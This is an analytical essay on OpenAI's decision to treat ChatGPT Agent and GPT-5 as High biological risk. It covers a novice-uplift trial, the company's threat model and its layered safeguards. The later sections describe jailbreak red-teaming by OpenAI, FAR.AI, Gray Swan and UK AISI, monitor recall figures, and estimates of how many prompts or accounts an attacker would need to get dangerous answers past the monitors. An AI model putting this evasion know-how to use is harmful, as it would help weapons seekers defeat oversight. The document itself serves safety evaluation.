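One possible explanation is that treating GPT-5 as High was easier than treating gpt-oss as High. By August, OpenAI had already built protections for ChatGPT Agent, so GPT-5 needed relatively little extra work. Treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant abandoning the release, since OpenAI can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer. There is no evidence that SAG reasoned this way. Still, a precautionary label is weaker evidence of a company's caution when the company applies it where doing so is easy.

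METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, all outside OpenAI, reviewed the method for the gpt-oss tests and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, and the changes included the new protocol-debugging test.

METR also asked for clear criteria for treating a model as High, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that the decision is "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning it had fixed them before seeing the results. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. METR counted the recommendation as only partially addressed. METR was working under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its review before publication, but METR says this didn't change its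 conclusions.

Fixed thresholds would offer some protection against a company changing its standard after it sees a model's score. But they can't reassure anyone outside OpenAI while they remain secret, and the holistic process would let SAG depart from them anyway.

### Was the precaution justified?

*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that the new model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. It acknowledged that ChatGPT Agent might meaningfully help novices, but suggested that o3 might too, since o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had never explained why o3 was below High. Another criticism in the post was that outsiders could not tell how OpenAI translated test results into risk, or which results would worry the company.

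If being close to the High threshold was enough reason to treat ChatGPT Agent as High, the same reason applied to o3, which had been close for three months without being treated that way. ChatGPT Agent's improvement in searching and combining sources is a fair reason to separate the two. The argument from cumulative gains implies that OpenAI had to start treating models as High at some point, but it doesn't explain why July was the right time rather than April.

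The opposite complaint is that OpenAI exaggerates the danger, since its models only repeat what anyone can find with a search engine. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who replied that this may have been true in 2024 but no longer was. Barak couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections.

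He argues that most people can't build a nuclear bomb because the materials are hard to obtain. Materials are less of an obstacle to making a biological weapon, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. A model that gives advice close to a specialist's could weaken that protection.

The case for acting early doesn't depend on trusting Barak, who is defending his employer's decision. If OpenAI applies safeguards too soon, some legitimate biologists get less useful answers for a while, whereas thousands of people could die if it applies them too late. Because the second harm is so much worse, and the most definitive evidence would be an attack, waiting for definitive evidence would be a poor policy.

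The weakness of the precautionary label is that it doesn't settle how much OpenAI's models help novices. OpenAI hasn't said what would count as definitive evidence, so it could keep treating each new model as High without ever finding out.

### A trial with real novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published some direct evidence in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus and simplified procedures. They received no protocols or technical instruction.

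The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, so that group is a reasonable stand-in for the framework's baseline of 2021 technology. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

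On single tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, designed after the trial, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial help.

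The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. It also shows that high test scores can mislead, because models that beat experts on written questions often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice may not know enough to notice such errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT Agent had predicted something similar when they stressed the importance of practical skill and the consequences of the model's errors.

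But the result doesn't show that ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 were below High. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

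A modest effect might still matter. In the pooled analysis, the completion rate on the core tasks was about 1.3 times as high, again with wide uncertainty. If that were right, about 87 novices in every thousand would finish instead of 66. OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" assistance, but it is unclear whether 21 more per thousand would qualify.

The participants also differed from the people OpenAI worries about. They had four hours of training in using AI, they could work on the tasks only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A committed attacker might prepare for longer and use the models better. But such a person would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

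The trial also didn't test OpenAI's two models properly. Participants had o3 from the start but GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, from 7 August, and ChatGPT Agent isn't on the list of models they could use. The results came out six months after GPT-5's release, when OpenAI had already moved on to newer models. SAG would have had to delay both launches by many months to get this kind of evidence, and would still have needed a much larger trial to settle the question.

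## The threat model and the protections put before the group

After OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High, SAG had to judge whether their protections were good enough. OpenAI's public summaries of the Safeguards Reports describe whom the company was worried about and how it meant to stop them.

### Two pathways to an attack

OpenAI used the same threat model for both releases and developed it with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including people from SecureBio. They began with the harms that highly capable AI might lead to, then worked out the steps an attacker would have to complete and where the attacker would turn to AI for help. Finally, they looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that an attacker might exploit at those points, such as gaps in its content policy.

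OpenAI concentrated on two pathways. In one, its AI helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them, which is the danger the definition of High describes. In the other, it helps experts create, modify and deploy known threats. The definition doesn't mention experts, but the specialists thought this scenario worrying enough that OpenAI also addressed it before launch. This partly makes up for OpenAI dropping the 2023 framework's clause on experts and new threats, since a modified pathogen may not be very different from a new one.

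OpenAI then mapped how attackers might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and listed dozens of techniques they might use. It calls a step "critical" if failing at it would stop attackers or severely slow them down, if the step is common to several kinds of attacker (states, terrorist organizations, individuals), and if AI gives central help with it. "Semi-critical" steps are also common, and AI helps with them, but some attackers could do without them. Buying a freezer might be essential to an attack, for instance, but it wouldn't count as critical because attackers don't need AI to do it. OpenAI used these categories to decide where to look for weaknesses first.

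OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to question the AI persistently, over weeks or months, to cause harm, and this is the most important assumption in its threat model. It is plausible for novices, because experiments fail and each failure raises new questions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices finished the core tasks, even with AI and weeks of laboratory time. If the assumption holds, OpenAI can tolerate an occasional dangerous answer as long as it keeps attackers from getting a steady supply, and it has weeks to notice the attempt.

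The assumption is less convincing for experts. A trained virologist might need only a few answers and could get them in an afternoon. OpenAI acknowledged that its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and promised to revisit them as conditions change. Its examples of such changes include growing hostility between states, unexpectedly capable public models, and changes in the number and regulation of laboratories that do experiments for remote customers.

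### What the models may explain

OpenAI turned the threat model into a classification of biological content, which it used to train its models, build automated monitors and find accounts that needed human review. The table shows the three main classes. Knowledge is "dual use" if it can serve both good and bad ends.

| Class | What it covers | Ordinary users | Vetted customers (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
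| Biological weaponization | Help with weapons that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Help that would meaningfully advance work on designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating agent | General answers without actionable detail | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual use | General scientific explanations and overviews | Answers | Answers |

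The high-risk class includes a lot of valuable research, such as research on vaccines and other medicines. OpenAI explained in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before it released ChatGPT Agent, that step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments could be dangerous if misused. It would therefore give the general public high-level insights that "support expert understanding" but withhold the detail a novice would need.

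This rule suits the novice pathway much better than the expert one, because novices can't fill in the missing detail themselves, while a hostile expert may need only the general idea.

Some requests also fall between the classes. A detailed procedure for purifying a harmless protein isn't high-risk, because a protein can't replicate. But it would help someone carry out an experiment, so by OpenAI's definition it isn't low-risk either. OpenAI published only the most important parts of its classification, and the full version may settle such cases.

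The public account has a larger gap on chemistry. In the framework, OpenAI promised safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and it treated the two models as High in the combined category. But the classes it published cover only biology, and its automated monitors begin by checking whether the content is about biology. For chemical weapons, OpenAI may rely on its ordinary training against giving illicit advice, or on protections it hasn't described.

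Vetted customers would get access through a "trusted access program", which OpenAI was still building when it released the two models. It intended the program for institutions working on biodefence and the life sciences, and planned to consider each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. By the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI was calling it the Life Science Research Special Access Program.

### One request through the layers

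Suppose someone asks ChatGPT Agent for detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. A fast AI model, the *topical classifier*, checks whether the content is about biology. Since it is, the classifier passes it to a slower model, the *reasoning monitor*, which determines which class the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI presumably uses two models to save time and money, because most conversations aren't about biology.

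The two models cover all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic. They check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. The tool calls matter because an agent can browse the web and run code before it answers, so it might do something dangerous that never appears in the final text.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT Agent itself to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. In this example, the user should get a refusal or a general answer. If a jailbreak defeats the training, the reasoning monitor should still block the response.

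OpenAI says that anyone seeking hazardous content would have to get past the model's training and every layer of the automated system, which slightly overstates the number of obstacles. The reasoning monitor checks only what the topical classifier passes on, so it can't block content that the classifier fails to recognize as biology. But the classifier checks each stage of the conversation, so it can still flag content it missed earlier, and OpenAI tuned it to flag too much rather than too little.

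OpenAI also scans conversations for violations of its usage policies, using automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats. It bans users who try to create a biological threat, takes measures against people who use several accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

In July 2026, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relayed Wall Street Journal reporting that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* added that OpenAI's systems blocked most of these requests. But some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts and didn't report any of the incidents to the authorities, which the law didn't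 require it to do.

So OpenAI did find and remove these users, but neither article says how long that took. They also don't say how many of the guides were about biological weapons rather than ordinary poisons, which are much less likely to kill thousands of people.

The last layer deals with failures found after release. OpenAI learns of them from social media, jailbreaks it detects in its own traffic, and a *bug bounty*, a program that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Researchers joined the bounty by application or invitation and tried to complete a series of steps with a single jailbreak. A rapid remediation team checks whether each reported jailbreak works and whether the automated systems missed it. The team then fixes the systems, updates the policy and the tests, and considers whether the model needs more training. OpenAI published no target time for these fixes for either release,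 although its framework suggests measuring how long they take.

Some of these layers were in use before July 2025. OpenAI wrote in June that it was already running early versions on several models, including o3, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach. This weakens the objection that OpenAI should have treated its models as High from April, when it released o3, because by June o3 had some of the same protections without being labeled High.

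OpenAI still uses separate layers of protection, and a test from late 2026 shows why they help. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reports that an early version of the model with its biology classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one hazardous test, while every version with the full protections refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused even without the classifiers. The classifiers had compensated for a weakness in the model's training, which SecureBio could detect only because it tested the layers separately.

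### Which claim each layer supports

In the system cards, OpenAI groups its protections under three claims called robustness, enforcement and access control. These are similar but not identical to the framework's three claims, which are robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access.

| Protection | Claim in the system cards | Closest claim in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Robustness | Robustness |
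| Topical classifier and reasoning monitor | Robustness | Usage monitoring |
| Account review and bans | Enforcement | Usage monitoring |
| Rapid remediation | Listed separately | Usage monitoring |
| Controls against theft of a helpful-only model | Access control | None (a security control) |
| Planned access for vetted customers | Listed separately | Trust-based access |

In the framework, OpenAI lists blocking unsafe requests and responses as a form of usage monitoring, and its main example of robustness is a model that refuses and can withstand jailbreaks. In the system cards, OpenAI instead counts the automated monitors towards robustness. This is reasonable, since an attacker cares only whether the answer arrives. But it lets OpenAI claim robustness for a product whose model often fails to withstand jailbreaks, provided the monitors catch the results.

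The robustness claim in the cards is that users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". This is a very strong claim, but it covers only the two pathways. The enforcement claim is that if a dangerous answer does reach a user, OpenAI will detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. This second claim depends heavily on the assumption that an attack takes weeks or months.

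"Trust-based access" concerns a model's legitimate users, while "access control", as OpenAI uses the term in the cards, means security against thieves who might steal a helpful-only version. The framework doesn't require all three claims, and OpenAI could hardly have claimed to trust everyone who used ChatGPT. Still, a reader who assumed the two lists were the same would wrongly think OpenAI had vetted its users.

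### Safe completions in GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the content classes and the automated monitors. It said the monitors covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, its "pro" setting and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. It didn't say this about the fast model, gpt-5-main, or about gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest reasoning model, which it offered to developers.

The main change was in training. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. This is a problem when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a question about fireworks, which might come from someone repairing a display or from someone with worse intentions. A model that can only answer in full or refuse can end up giving dangerous instructions to an attacker or turning away a person with an ordinary problem.

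OpenAI's new method, *safe completions*, trains the model to consider whether its answer is safe instead of whether the user is. The model learns to help as much as the safety policy allows. This suits biology, where a detailed procedure may be dangerous even when a general explanation is harmless. A convincing cover story should also help an attacker less, because the limit on detail applies to everyone.

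OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3, which it had trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments. It reports that safe completions made answers safer, especially on dual-use questions, and more helpful overall. The remaining failures were less severe.

In biology, safe completions changed how the model learned to follow OpenAI's rules, but the two rules, on weapons and dual-use topics, were the same for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT Agent to give general answers to dual-use questions.

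### Why the API is harder to police

ChatGPT's users have accounts with OpenAI, so OpenAI can connect one person's requests over time and ban that person. When developers use the API, OpenAI's customer is the developer, who may be passing on requests from thousands of people. If some of these requests are dangerous, OpenAI can't easily tell whether the developer is responsible or one of its users is acting without its knowledge. Banning the developer could cut off thousands of innocent people, but doing nothing would let the attacker continue.

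Developers can also attach their own instructions to every request, which OpenAI acknowledged could let them get around its guardrails. To prevent this, it trains its models to prioritize OpenAI's instructions over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's.

For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a *safety identifier*, a code that a developer can send with each request to show which user made it. According to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*, the code replaced an older field with the same purpose. Developers are supposed to create it by scrambling the user's username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognize a returning user without learning who they are.

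The identifier is optional. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer start using identifiers, and it may withdraw access if the developer declines. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends identifiers without requiring them.

The system also relies on developers to be honest and competent, because they assign the codes. A malicious developer could supply false ones. Products that don't require a login can send a session code, which identifies a visit rather than a person, so banning that code may achieve very little.

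Once OpenAI has flagged a user, it can hold back the model's output until the monitor has checked it. The API can normally send an answer as the model writes it, so a user might read something dangerous before the monitor has finished. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers that a flagged user sees nothing until the check is complete, and never sees any part of an answer that fails. In other cases, OpenAI may run the monitor while the model is writing and stop the answer if necessary. This is faster for legitimate users, but someone may already have read the beginning of a harmful answer.

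If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models. It tells developers that it currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a biologist blocked by mistake can't get the decision reversed. With GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI was still applying extra checks of this kind to some biology requests in the API and in its coding product, Codex, and planned to bring them to ChatGPT.

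OpenAI can also act against a whole organization. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. A week's notice is reasonable for an honest company that has to track down one bad user, and it fits the assumption that an attack takes weeks or months. But an expert who needs only a few answers could ask for them all within that week, and OpenAI would have to rely on blocking each answer.

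If OpenAI suspects a developer of trying to get around its safeguards, it can delay output, review the account manually or suspend access without waiting for the end of a warning period. It may also require payment or identity details before a developer can use the models. OpenAI lists identity checks under trust-based access in its framework, though knowing who customers are doesn't show that they are trustworthy.

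Some API customers have an agreement, often called *zero data retention*, that OpenAI won't retain the answers its models give them. OpenAI still screens these answers for harmful biological and chemical information as the model produces them, and it can take action if it finds any. But the threat model predicts persistent questioning over weeks or months, and each question may look innocent by itself. Human reviewers would find such a pattern much harder to recognize without the earlier answers, and OpenAI hasn't said what record it keeps, if any, when it flags an answer.

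## How the protections were tested, and what the tests found

OpenAI measured how often its trained models and automated monitors failed, and had people attack the products before release. Its system cards give what it calls "select results".

For GPT-5, OpenAI organized new attacks by human testers but reused some of its results from ChatGPT Agent.

| What OpenAI wanted to know | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 |
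|---|---|---|
| How often does the model itself respond safely? | Tested | Tested on the same prompts |
| How often do the monitors catch dangerous content? | Tested | Earlier results reused |
| Can biologists get past the protections? | One campaign | Three campaigns |
| Can outside organizations and governments get past them? | Tested | Tested |
| Does the protected product help novices? | Quiz | No new test reported |
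| Do dangerous requests lead to bans? | Two-day test | No new test reported |

### How often the models responded safely

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent two sets of biology prompts. One came from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who had tried to get forbidden information out of the product. The other contained borderline and high-risk requests that resembled real users' messages. A response counted as safe if the model refused or kept to harmless generalities. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same prompts.

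The table shows the share of safe responses from the model alone, without any help from the monitors.

| Model | Expert prompts | Prompts resembling real use |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

On the expert prompts, ChatGPT Agent responded unsafely 12.1% of the time and GPT-5 did so 7.9% of the time. Both did better than o3 and o4-mini. On the more realistic prompts, GPT-5 did about one percentage point worse than ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts each set contained, so it is hard to tell whether that gap is due to chance.

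GPT-5 also had an advantage on the expert prompts because the experts had written them while attacking ChatGPT Agent, and prompts refined against one model may work less well on another. A real attacker would refine prompts against GPT-5 itself, which a fixed set of prompts can't reproduce.

According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tasks, many of which were openly hazardous. But it seldom or never refused the questions in SecureBio's knowledge tests, including those about dangerous pathogens. The perfect refusal rate therefore doesn't extend to everything a malicious user might find helpful.

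### How often the monitors caught dangerous content

OpenAI reports two main figures for each automated check. *Recall* is the share of relevant content that the check catches, and *precision* is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Check | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons content or high-risk dual-use content | 0.838 | 0.647 |

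OpenAI tested the topical classifier on text representative of ordinary traffic, with machine-generated labels, and set its sensitivity to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what the classifier flagged wasn't about biology, but this does little harm because the reasoning monitor then checks the flagged content more closely.

The reasoning monitor missed about one in six dangerous examples in a test that OpenAI had made deliberately hard. OpenAI filled it with successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and with cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labelled the examples by hand. The monitor would probably catch a larger share of plainly dangerous answers, but a skilled attacker would try to produce answers that are hard to detect.

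Its precision of 0.647 means that about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI accepted these errors to catch more dangerous content. The false alarms inconvenience legitimate biologists and could fill the queue for human review with harmless accounts.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used the same monitors and "did not conduct additional testing", so it reprinted these figures. But the monitors now had different text to classify. The partial answers that safe completions encourage may fall close to the border where the monitor is least accurate, and developers' instructions in the API could also change what GPT-5 wrote. The monitor's recall on GPT-5's answers might have been higher or lower than 0.838, and rerunning the test on those answers would have measured it. OpenAI does have some indirect evidence, because its human testers attacked GPT-5 with a prototype of the monitoring system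 running.

### What the figures imply together

The two monitors stop an unsafe answer only if both flag it. If they fail independently, they catch about 80.4% of unsafe answers (0.960 × 0.838) and miss the other 19.6%.

ChatGPT Agent responded unsafely to 12.1% of the expert prompts. If the monitors' failures are also independent of the model's, the share of those prompts that gets a dangerous answer through to the user is:

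12.1% × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%

An attacker who tried 30 such prompts would have about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 0.52). For GPT-5, where the success rate per prompt was 1.5%, an even chance would take about 45 tries.

The 2.4% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the real failure rate. The three figures behind it come from different test sets, so they do not describe a single group of prompts. The monitor's test was unusually hard, which would make 2.4% too high. The monitors can also flag a conversation at more than one point. An answer can break OpenAI's policy without being accurate or useful enough to help anyone make a weapon.

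For other reasons, 2.4% is too low. If every trick that defeated the model also defeated the monitors, the full 12.1% would get through, and an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries. Attackers also learn from each failure, so their thirtieth prompt should be better than their first.

The calculation is more useful for thinking about account bans. On the same assumptions, the monitors block about four unsafe answers for every one they miss. An attacker who needed 20 unsafe answers to make progress would therefore trigger about 80 blocks while getting them. That would take about eight accounts if OpenAI banned each account after ten blocks, or about 80 if it banned each after a single block.

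Even monitors that miss some attempts can make a persistent attacker easy to spot. Whether that stops the attacker depends on how fast OpenAI acts and how hard it is to open another account. *ChatGPT Agent*, the AI Lab Watch post, called the model's training and monitor "moderately robust" but argued that bans probably wouldn't work because people would just use several accounts.

This calculation would not hold for a universal jailbreak, because someone with a method that the monitors reliably miss can keep asking questions without being blocked. OpenAI's best chance to catch the attacker is earlier, while they are still developing the method and failing often.

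Before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI tested its enforcement process by sending red-teamers' traffic through it for two days. Every red-teamer active in that period ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI notices people who attack the product openly and repeatedly. But OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it banned, how long this took, or whether anyone tried to return under a new name. The red-teamers also had no reason to hide, and they presumably sent many more dangerous requests in two days than a careful attacker would.

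OpenAI reports no such test for GPT-5, so it published no evidence on whether safety identifiers would let it find and ban the right person in the API.

### What the biologists found

Sixteen people with biosafety-relevant PhDs attacked ChatGPT Agent through a pre-release version of its website. All had taken part in earlier biosafety tests of OpenAI's reasoning models. The safety training and early versions of the monitors were in place. Each tester chose a scoring guide based on OpenAI's threat model and tried to score as high as possible.

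The testers submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 that they thought were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Of these 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed the problem before the launch or decided, after a manual review, that its policy allowed the content.

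OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 16 were real weaknesses and how many were harmless answers with misleadingly high scores. It also hasn't published the thresholds. The testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting, so 16 out of 179 isn't a failure rate. A reader would need the number of attempts or the hours of work to judge how hard the product was to break, and OpenAI gives neither for this campaign.

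OpenAI ran three testing campaigns on GPT-5. In one, people who held or were studying for PhDs compared its responses with o3's and judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time (95% confidence interval: 53% to 67%). In another, testers worked with one of the two models and tried to get the most complete answers they could, as measured by ten scoring guides. The scores were similar, though o3 often provided slightly more information.

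These results suggest that GPT-5 was modestly safer than o3. They don't help much in deciding whether GPT-5's safeguards were sufficient, because o3 was below High and didn't have to meet the standard for High models.

The remaining campaign was more like a real attack. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology to look for jailbreaks in the API over ten days. About half had experience trying to jailbreak OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. They discussed their work on Slack and built on each other's discoveries.

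Testers reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours of work, or about one every eight hours. OpenAI says most of them contained some forbidden content, but it judged that only three were specific and actionable enough to be practically useful for developing a biological weapon. According to OpenAI, the monitor would have blocked all three.

That is one useful result per 127 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. Because there were only three results, the true average could plausibly be from about 40 to 600 hours. The testers were trained biologists who shared their findings, so a lone novice would probably need longer. But the persistent attacker in OpenAI's threat model could spend this many hours.

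The safety of GPT-5 in this test therefore depended heavily on the monitor. OpenAI's statement that the monitor "would have" blocked the three useful answers suggests that OpenAI checked them afterwards. If so, the testers never had a chance to change their prompts and try again after those blocks, as a real attacker would.

### What outside organizations found

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT Agent. It found three vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some but not all layers of protection. FAR.AI concluded that the product seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

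FAR.AI also warned that the protections depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. If someone compromised that monitoring, there might be little left to stop a dangerous answer. Still, it thought monitoring the reasoning was more robust than monitoring only the final answer, because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do.

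For GPT-5, FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the API. It again found several partial vulnerabilities, along with a possible way past the whole monitoring system, though it made the model's answers much worse. FAR.AI found no attack that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. One general-purpose technique got past some of the layers and would have let FAR.AI extract some information, but OpenAI says this would have triggered enforcement in practice.

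OpenAI was still working on some of these weaknesses when it released GPT-5 and planned to strengthen the system afterwards. In a later update, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI judged GPT-5's safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3, and said its testing had led to fixes.

Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, tested GPT-5 on a much larger scale. Its participants made 28,367 attempts on the ten scoring guides and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were not actual violations.

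The monitor caught all 58 of the dangerous answers in the sample. At the recall of 0.838 measured in OpenAI's own test, it would have caught about 49. This supports the view that OpenAI's test was harder than a typical attack. But a monitor that missed 5% of such answers would catch 58 in a row about one time in twenty. The examples also came from only six types of jailbreak, so they provide less evidence than 58 independent attacks would.

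The system blocked Gray Swan's participants once every four messages on average. If real attackers triggered blocks at that rate, and each used only one account, OpenAI would soon have ample grounds to ban them.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also tested GPT-5. More than 70 of its security and safety experts took part, and automated tools added almost a million hostile conversations. The tests covered 18 areas of harm, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for both novices and experts. Microsoft found that GPT-5 strongly resisted generic single-message jailbreaks. Attacks tailored to the model and spread over several messages sometimes worked, but they took a lot of effort and generally produced only moderately severe content. OpenAI published no separate figures for biology.

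The total amount of testing is not entirely clear. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers across all its campaigns. CyberScoop quoted a figure of more than 9,000 hours from the same card, so OpenAI has apparently revised the number. Both totals include work on violent attacks and on *prompt injections* (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). OpenAI lists about 460 hours specifically for biology, 380 from the API campaign and 80 from FAR.AI, but gives no hours for its other biology campaigns.

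### What the government testers found

The most successful attackers worked for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They started by testing o3 and an earlier version of the protections. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

OpenAI patched all seven before publishing its system card and planned to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. So UK AISI had apparently not tested the final repairs when the product launched. *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that once OpenAI had fixed the known vulnerabilities, outsiders couldn't tell how hard it would be to find new ones. The most useful figure would have been the time UK AISI needed to find another universal attack after the last repair.

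UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged most of the resulting answers, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI knew about this jailbreak when it released GPT-5 on 7 August, and wrote in the system card published that day that the jailbreak "is being patched".

OpenAI says that anyone developing this attack in practice would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. It doesn't say when it finished the patch or whether the attack was universal.

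UK AISI had help that ordinary attackers lack. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (September 2025), the team could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitors. OpenAI also gave the team prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. For some tests, OpenAI turned off particular protections, and it turned off account bans.

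This access made weaknesses much easier to find, so UK AISI's success doesn't show that a typical attacker would have succeeded. But OpenAI had disabled bans, so nobody showed that they would have stopped the attack on GPT-5. The argument about flags applies mainly to the person who develops a jailbreak, because someone who obtained a finished one might set off very few flags.

UK AISI began this work in May 2025 and met OpenAI's staff about once a week until GPT-5's release. It sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by training its classifiers further, fixing the product and correcting how it enforced its policies. Some of the reports described configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. UK AISI found these errors only because it tested the whole product. A monitor's recall doesn't account for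 content that the monitor never receives, so with these errors the published figures could have greatly overstated the actual protection.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports the claim of progress but also shows its limits. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a public technique to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system. Finding one in the later system took more than seven hours and a new technique. The report doesn't name the systems, so these times can't be assigned to ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

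UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It says they work reliably and produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't prove that the information is correct or that a novice could use it.

Xander Davies, who leads this work at UK AISI, named ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 among the products his team had helped secure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributed the difference to companies' targeted investment. He also expected attackers to keep developing better methods and thought the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

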